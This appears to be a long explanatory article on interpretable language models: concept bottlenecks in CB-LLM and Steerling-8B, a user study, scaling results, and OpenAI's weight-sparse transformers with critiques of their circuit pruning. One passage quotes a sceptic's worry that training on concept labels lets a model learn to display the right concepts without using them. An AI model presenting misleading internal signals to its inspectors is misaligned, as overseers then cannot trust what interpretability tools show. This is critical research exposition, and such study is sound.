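A short list of concepts can't determine every next word, so the text-generating version of CB-LLM, based on Llama 3 8B, has an unnamed layer beside the concept layer. Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to keep the concepts out of the unnamed layer. They trained a small linear classifier to detect the concepts from that layer's output, and trained the layer to make the classifier do no better than chance.

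They tested this by forcing one concept on, switching the others off and checking whether the model wrote about the chosen topic. Adversarial training raised the success rate from 57% to 82% for film reviews and from 21% to 76% for DBpedia's 14 topics. Before that training, the unnamed layer had evidently carried much of the information about the topic. It may still carry some in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

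The effect on writing quality varied by dataset. Sun and colleagues used the original Llama 3 to measure the generated text's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. CB-LLM's perplexity was 13.0 on Yelp reviews, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3, but it was slightly lower than the ordinary model's on DBpedia. They consider the differences too small to affect quality.

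These results are better evidence that the concepts can steer the model's output than that they explain it. The model had only 2 to 14 concepts, taken from the dataset labels, and the tests did not measure how much of each word's logit came from them. The ordinary model received no steering score, although users can steer such a model by asking it to write about sport, for example.

### Do concepts help people make decisions?

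Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottlenecks on 705 people. In the first of two experiments, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. Some had no help, some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw six concepts such as "time pressure", and some could also edit those concepts. The model classified 80% of these emails correctly.

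| | No help | Verdict only | Verdict and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails judged correctly | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds identified correctly | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, the three groups that had help did not differ significantly overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its verdict. Seeing the concepts apparently helped them notice mistakes, whereas the transparency of the apartment-price model had not. Editing the concepts brought no further benefit.

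Editing seemed more useful in the second experiment, in which participants told two species of sparrow apart. Those who edited at least one concept identified 86% of the birds, significantly more than people who saw only the verdict. But the editors may have been more motivated, since about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to check. Many concepts in text are harder to check than a striped chest in a photo. For example, people can disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure.

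## What happens when a concept-based model is scaled to 8 billion parameters?

The text-writing version of CB-LLM had at most 14 named concepts, which its designers added to a finished model. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (weights), has 33,732 named concepts and learned them from the start of its training.

Guide Labs' February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first interpretable one that lets users trace every token to the input, to understandable concepts and to the training data. In their June technical report, Madsen and colleagues argue that such models become both more capable and easier to understand as developers scale them up. If they are right, purpose-built models need not fall further behind ordinary ones as both get larger.

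### A library of 33,732 concepts

No existing list of concepts was broad enough to label a whole pretraining corpus, so Madsen and colleagues built one, called Atlas, in three stages:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion weights, tagged each passage with phrases about its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
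2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The same model named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to assign the concepts to new text and ran it on about 11 billion passages.

Steerling-8B learned from the third-stage labels, which are the weakest. On held-out passages, a model judge gave the assigned concepts an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Concepts derived directly from the original tags averaged 3.50. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, but a typical training label still names something far from central to its passage.

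Most of the concepts are topics. Science accounts for 38% of them, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. The labels also cover about 80 tones and 38 kinds of demographic reference, which would interest an auditor looking for discrimination.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ that are unusually common in its passages, ranked by

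$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "mortgage" is one word in 100,000 overall but one in 500 in passages about home loans, its lift is 200. Nine annotators tried to name 100 concepts from these word lists alone. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name.

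| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas (written by the language model) | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did at least as well as the human ones, and the low scores for the decoys show that the annotators weren't approving everything. But the 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library. The word lists also came from labelled passages rather than from Steerling-8B, so a name can fit the passages even if the model's variable for that concept also represents something else.

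### A model that fills in blanks

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. In training, its developers replaced random tokens with a mask token, and the model learned to restore the originals. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where its confidence is highest, and repeats this until the block is complete. Each position can use its whole block and all earlier blocks, but not later ones.

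Guide Labs chose this design partly to support explanations. Steerling-8B can use its mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients, whereas a model that only predicts the next token has no trained representation of an absent word. Steerling-8B was trained on both ends of the path from the mask to the real word but not on the vectors between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe every point on the path as a state from training.

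To trace an output to training data, the system retrieves training passages whose representations are similar to the output's. Madsen and colleagues make clear that this measures similarity, not influence, so a retrieved passage may have had no effect on the output.

### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It takes the final hidden state $h$ and gives each of the 33,732 known concepts a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1. It also scores 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. Every concept has its own learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the module adds these vectors up in proportion to their scores:

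$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The logit for a token $y$ then splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Within the first term, concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,(W_y \cdot K_i)$. In the finished model, only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and 128 unknown ones contribute at each token, so the list is short enough to inspect.

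Four losses with equal weights train the model. The language-modelling loss penalizes wrong guesses for masked tokens, the concept loss penalizes disagreement with the Atlas labels, and the independence loss penalizes overlap between the known and unknown parts. The reconstruction loss makes the unknown part supply what the labelled concepts leave out. If $\hat{k}^*$ is the known part calculated from the Atlas labels, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masked tokens, then

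$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \hat{u}_t - (h_t - \hat{k}^*_t) \rVert^2.$$

The unknown part therefore works much like a sparse autoencoder that learns alongside the model.

Two further measures discourage the model from bypassing or misusing the named concepts. The developers applied dropout to the residual, randomly removing some of it during training so that predictions can't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, they also replaced the module's own concept scores with the Atlas labels for much of the training, an approach that resembles independent training. They tested this replacement on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, measuring label alignment, the match between a concept's name and the words it promotes. Alignment was about 2.6 out of 5 when they phased the replacement out completely during pretraining, compared with 3.7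 when they kept it half the time.

The developers phased it out at the end because no labels are available when people use the model. Label alignment held steady, but none of the four metrics measures leakage directly.

### An exact sum is weak evidence

The three terms always add up to the logit because the residual is defined as the remainder, so they would do so even if the concept scores were random. If the module gives "steady income" 5 points that the hidden state doesn't contain, the residual or the unknown part will be 5 points lower, and the total will still equal the logit.

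Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that the state passed to the output is identical to $h$. With dropout off, deleting the module from the finished model would therefore leave its predictions unchanged. Editing a concept score changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would cancel the edit. This design differs from a sparse autoencoder attached later mainly in its training, where the concept labels and dropout helped shape $h$ itself.

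The evidence for the explanations therefore has to come from the size of the residual and the accuracy of the names. Here is an invented example in which the model prefers "approve" to "reject" in a loan decision:

| | "Approve" | "Reject" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Residual | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

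For "approve", the concept contribution is $(3.5 + 1.9)/6.0 = 0.90$, but the named share is only $3.5/6.0 = 0.58$. Even 0.58 overstates how much the named concepts explain, because the choice between the two words depends on the difference between their logits, and named concepts account for only 0.1 of that 1.0 difference. This could easily happen if the concepts are mostly topics, since a concept such as "loan applications" would raise both words' logits by about the same amount.

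Madsen and colleagues report only the combined score, not a separate figure for named concepts. Guide Labs has released the model, so outsiders could calculate the share from named concepts, both for single logits and for differences between logits.

### The scores at full size

The developers pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, trained it on 150 billion more in a second stage called mid-training, and then tuned it to follow instructions.

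| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

After mid-training, the residual accounted for only about 12% of the average logit, but even a small residual can affect accuracy. When the developers removed it from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, concept contribution rose to 1.0 by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing scores 25%).

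The label alignment score of 3.77 falls between "partially represent the concept", with significant off-topic words, and "mostly represent" it. The judge was again Mistral-Small-3.1, which also wrote the tags and names, so it may have favoured its own labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* lets readers try a similar test by matching labels such as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography" to the words each concept promotes. The test would be harder with closely related concepts, like the decoys in the human study, because concepts as different as these are easy to tell apart.

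The concept loss of 0.002 looks impressive but reveals little. In the held-out passages, the annotator assigned about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each passage, so a randomly chosen concept is present with probability $q \approx 0.00024$. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept this same probability would have a loss of

$$-q \log q - (1 - q)\log(1 - q) \approx 0.0023,$$

which also rounds to 0.002. The validation passages may carry a somewhat different number of labels, but a score this close to that of a module that ignores the text isn't good evidence that Steerling-8B detects concepts accurately.

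### Does interpretability improve with scale?

To study scaling, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. At each of four compute budgets per family, they trained models of several sizes and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. They then fitted power laws for the lowest loss, $\mathcal{L}^* = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$, and the best model size, $P^* = b\,C^{\alpha_P}$, where $C$ is the amount of compute.

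| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Estimated floor of the loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The floor, which comes from a separate fit, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Floors can't be compared between next-token and diffusion models, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimated upper bound.

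Ten times more compute lowers the loss of a diffusion model by 15% with the concept module and 11% without it, but Madsen and colleagues warn that the difference is probably an artefact. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. It holds back the small models the most, which makes loss appear to improve faster with scale than it really does.

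The artefact also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. The offset is a shift in the exponents, and curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart. If the shift is an artefact, the true gap at large sizes can't be determined from the study. There was no sign of a growing penalty, but nobody measured the penalty directly by training an 8-billion-weight version without the module.

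The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets.

Over that distance, their forecast of the loss was good. They fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = F + r\,P^{-\alpha} + s\,D^{-\beta}$$

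to the small diffusion models with concepts, where $P$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $F$ is the floor and the other letters are fitted constants. It predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats, the unit of this loss, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability about 10% lower than predicted. A straight line through the best small models on logarithmic axes missed by 0.47. Developers can evidently plan a large concept-based model from small ones, although this doesn't show that it will match an ordinary model.

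The four interpretability metrics also improved with compute in both families that had the module, but the fits were modest. Compute explained 49% to 75% of the variation among models, and a formula with separate terms for size and training text explained 62% to 94%. Increasing model size mainly improved concept detection and the separation of the known part from the unknown part, while adding training text mainly improved label alignment. No single way of dividing a compute budget between size and training text was best for every metric.

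For diffusion models, the fits give a 90% interval of about 3.8 to 5 for the highest achievable label alignment. Steerling-8B scores 3.77, so it might be close to its limit or well below it.

| | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Actual, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Label alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

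Label alignment fell short of both predictions. It had peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then declined. The independence loss was lower than one formula predicted but more than twice what the other predicted. These metrics do show a trend among the small models, but the largest model only partly supports it.

The metrics require a concept module, so the scaling study couldn't show whether the concept-based models were easier to explain than the plain ones. It did produce the models needed to test this, since each plain family used the same data and training settings as its concept-based counterpart. But Madsen and colleagues compared the plain models only on loss and didn't apply post-hoc tools to them.

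### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
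| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind, close to the stated figure. After instruction tuning, the others average 45.4 and the gap grows to 26%. Banks and hospitals would normally use the instruction-tuned version, so the 26% gap matters more to them. The comparison models also date from 2023 to early 2025.

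Steerling-8B has a higher average score than the two weakest base models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, only because of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. It scored 44.4% on GSM8K, up from 14.0% before mid-training added more mathematics. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B would average 53%, Llama 2 54% and DeepSeek 55%.

The concept module's share of the deficit is hard to determine, because Steerling-8B also had less compute and its developers made mistakes unrelated to the concepts. They raised the share of masked tokens too far during pretraining, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also trained it on too little mathematics and code. The diffusion design doesn't seem to be the main handicap, because LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, did much better with more compute.

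### Steering with concepts

If a vector represents the concept it is named for, adding it to the model's hidden state should produce text about that concept. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents this as a way to add, remove and combine concepts without retraining or prompt engineering.

Madsen and colleagues tested it on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A model judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either one is low.

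| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining: no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining: concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining: steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training: steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly works, but prompting with the concept's name and description worked about as well overall and produced better text. The mid-trained model, which might do better than the pretrained one, has no prompting score. Prompting also works on any general-purpose model, so these results don't give a buyer much reason to choose Steerling-8B for control alone.

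After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the developers injected them. During mid-training, the developers therefore taught the model to respond to injected vectors. One new loss rewarded the module for detecting the injected concept, and another rewarded the model for producing words typical of it. Steering improved, but it became weaker evidence about explanations, because a model trained to react to an injected vector may not rely on that vector in its ordinary predictions. Label alignment measures the association between concepts and words, which the second loss also trains.

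Removing a concept can have odd side effects. Guide Labs' earlier announcement, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, shows a few examples of interventions that removed an unwanted concept. But Madsen and colleagues found that simply subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so they had to change the method to only lower logits. The concept's vector evidently affects words unrelated to its name, and a list of concept contributions would include those unexplained effects too.

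### What the concepts don't explain

Steerling-8B's explanation starts at the concept scores, as the restaurant-review classifier's does, but a much larger network produces those scores. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the 32 transformer layers below the module. The explanation might show that the concept "missed payments" counted against a loan applicant, but not what raised that concept's score.

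In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic describes the model as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output. The sceptic also calls the use of concept labels in training the "Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to display the right concepts without using them.

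The first point is largely fair, given how the unknown part learns. The second is plausible but unproven. The concept loss rewards the model for making labels detectable in $h$, whether or not they affect its choice of words. Dropout on the residual counteracts this by forcing some predictions to depend more on the concepts. The named share of logit differences would help show which effect is stronger.

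### An outside test in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's internals could correct its mistakes. They gave 400 patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention, to Steerling-8B and to Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. Steerling-8B recognized 35% of the urgent cases and Qwen 45%.

The researchers then changed the scores of the 20 Steerling-8B concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. On the 200 cases written by a doctor, their best setting fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had correctly detected. Changing random concepts fixed 26 and lost 29. The difference was not statistically significant, so the chosen concepts were no more useful than random ones for correcting the model.

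Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute very little to the model's computation, partly because 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01. This is weak evidence because the design lets only 32 of the 33,732 known concepts (about 0.09%) count at each token. A more damaging finding is that the hazard concepts had almost the same scores in the cases Steerling-8B caught as in those it missed, so an auditor reading them would have had little warning of a mistake.

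Post-hoc tools gave mixed results on Qwen. Adding a direction calculated from Qwen's correct and missed cases fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct detections, but the researchers tested it on the same cases they had used to calculate it. A sparse autoencoder changed nothing, though they had trained it on only 62,662 tokens. Linear probes ranked an urgent case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. This may partly reflect writing style, because a doctor wrote most of the urgent cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only told those two sources apart would score about 83%.

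The comparison is not matched, because the two models differ in architecture, training data and compute. Steerling-8B was also probably the untuned base version released in February, whereas Qwen had been trained to follow instructions. The scoring relied on keywords, and a more careful version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. Basu and colleagues changed the concept scores inside the module, while Guide Labs steers by adding concept vectors in earlier layers, which is the method it trained the model to respond to. Their result is evidence against correcting Steerling-8B by editing concept scores, but they did not test Guide Labs' method on these cases.

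## Does removing most of a model's connections make it easier to explain?

The concepts in Steerling-8B explain the last step of its computation but don't make the 32 layers below them readable. OpenAI designed its weight-sparse transformers, released in November 2025, to have readable layers. These models have no named concepts. Training sets nearly all of their weights to zero, which removes the corresponding connections, and people then try to trace the remaining connections from input to output.

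In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the hidden state. OpenAI says each neuron in its sparse models has only a few dozen connections. If superposition is what makes neurons hard to interpret, having fewer connections should help, because spreading one concept over many neurons requires many connections.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used an architecture close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero:

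$$W \leftarrow \text{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the ordinary update, and $\text{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ entries furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2, the weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.3 and −0.5 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.5. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if one of them is large enough. Training starts with all the weights, and $k$ shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

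The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. This mild limit made the models easier to interpret for a given level of capability, but a stricter limit worsened the trade-off between interpretability and capability.

One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the final logits based on the most recent token so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The table is large but easy to read because each entry concerns just one pair of tokens.

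### How pruning finds a circuit

Even a very sparse model can have millions of connections, so the researchers isolated the ones that matter for a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

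They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one entry and writes to one entry therefore forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

Pruning gives every node a switch, which has the same setting for all tokens and all prompts. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text. An optimizer then looks for the switch settings that minimize

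$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda n,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes left on and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Finally, the researchers adjust $n$ until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescale the circuit's logits. To find good settings for the optimizer, they ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task. The search is therefore very thorough, which helps it find small circuits but also gives it many chances to find one that the full model doesn't use.

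### Are the circuits really 16 times smaller?

The main experiment compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense model, which uses nearly all its weights, at a similar pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Freezing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

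This comparison is better matched than most because the two models predicted text about equally well and the researchers pruned both by the same method. But they measured circuit size in edges, and a node in a sparse model has few edges by design. A sparse circuit could therefore have far fewer edges than a dense one without having fewer nodes for a person to understand.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that removing 70% or 90% of image classifiers' weights left circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes than before. However, Zhang removed the weights after ordinary training, whereas OpenAI's models were trained with few weights and may be organized differently.

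The choice of units also affects how large a dense model's circuits look, as Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the models. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions. More training text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

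### A circuit for closing strings

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. One of the circuits closes strings, using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Its main step relies on an attention head. At each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies to the current position. The circuit works as follows:

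1. The opening quotation mark sets one entry of the hidden state if it is single and a different entry if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these entries. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is always about the same, so the head finds the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
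4. The head copies the second neuron's value to the last token. A positive value raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative value raises the logit for a single one.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't. The explanation therefore covers only how the model closes strings, not everything these neurons do.

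### A circuit for counting brackets

A Python list that contains other lists may end with two closing brackets, while a simple list ends with one, and the model must output the right number. According to the researchers' interpretation of the circuit, one attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

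An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. After 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model should wrongly close only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake by raising a simple list's average to 0.2 after 10 tokens.

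Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low loss, because it shows that the explanation predicts how the full model behaves on new inputs. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists, which shows that studying a sparse model can uncover a weakness in ordinary ones.

The explanation is still a simplification. The researchers removed some redundant parts of the circuit by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They could only partially explain the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable.

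### A replication finds circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on simple English stories. It covered three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark.

The replication measured circuits in nodes, so it avoided the problem with counting edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but the replication found four signs that they didn't match what the full model was doing.

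One test used a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed only about 10 nodes. Nodes in a large network often cancel each other out, so switching off selected nodes can produce behaviour that the full network doesn't have.

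Second, one circuit left out a step that the full model relied on. To predict a pronoun, the full model used an attention head that attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded to names and barely to anything else.

Third, pruning changed what some nodes represented. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Labels based on the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong for these nodes in the full model.

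The fourth problem was that circuits could fail on new kinds of input. The two-name task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The researcher ran pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, although the full model gave it 81% on average. Circuits from the same model and settings could behave completely differently depending on the random starting point.

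The replication switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this usually produced smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, as OpenAI did. Its author suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. The four problems may therefore be less severe in OpenAI's circuits.

The author concludes that the pruning method is flawed, leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising, and recommends repeating the comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits. These conclusions seem fair. The objections do little to weaken the bracket experiment because it tested the full model. They matter more for the 16-fold difference, which depends on pruning alone.

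### Can better pruning settle it?

One flaw comes from the layers that rescale the hidden state to a standard size. Switching off nodes makes the hidden state smaller, so these layers amplify what is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. In the replication, freezing the scaling at the full model's values made circuits much larger. These circuits generalized better to sentences with two names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

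The flaw can also bias comparisons between models. Zhang limited the amplification in image classifiers and found that, without the limit, circuits from heavily pruned models look smaller than they should. If something similar happens in language models, the true advantage of sparse training could be larger or smaller than 16-fold.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also warns that replacing activations with zeros or averages can produce a new solution instead of revealing the original one. It recommends using the node's activation from a prompt where the crucial detail, such as the gender of a pronoun, is different. But Gao and colleagues found that swapping activations between paired prompts can cause pruning to remove too much. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap doesn't disturb the nodes that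 copy the name, and pruning discards them. Another proposal is to switch off random or deliberately difficult combinations of the unwanted nodes, so that the optimizer can't rely on any one combination.

### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not use pruning. They set one MLP weight to zero at a time and recorded where in the training text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule, as Python code, for when that weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

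To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $\Delta$ is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere and $\Delta_f$ is the rise that remains when it still works wherever rule $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, but removing it only where the rule doesn't apply raises it by 0.00004. Recovery is then 90%. The researchers also tested the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. A rule passed if the first recovery was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would give 100% recovery without explaining anything.

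The tests covered OpenAI's sparse model, the sparse and dense models from the replication, and Pythia-70M, a small general-purpose model. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose rules passed on new text.

| Model | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Replication, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Replication, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
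| Pythia-70M | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A conference abstract with a similar title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, in line with the first column. The second column is more trustworthy because many of the dense models' passes depended on which text the researchers used. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

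The most informative comparison is between the replication's two models, because they have the same architecture. The sparse model has about 2% as many nonzero weights as the dense one, or 100 for every 5,000. About 90 of those 100 weights have no reliable rule, compared with about 4,900 of the 5,000. However, the two models are not equally capable, so part of this difference may come from the sparse model doing less.

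A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most rules also depend only on the current token or its neighbours, so they would miss a weight that responds to meaning. Within these limits, the study supports sparse training without relying on pruning. For one neuron that responds to numbers in OpenAI's model, the rules separated weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects numbers" would hide.

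### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also involves dense calculations, because any zero weight might need to become nonzero again, and training leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

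Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but the researchers don't expect them to become as efficient as dense ones, even on specialized hardware. They therefore doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. In a summary, Gao and colleagues describe their longer-term goal as a fully interpretable model about as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Such a model could help researchers understand larger ones.

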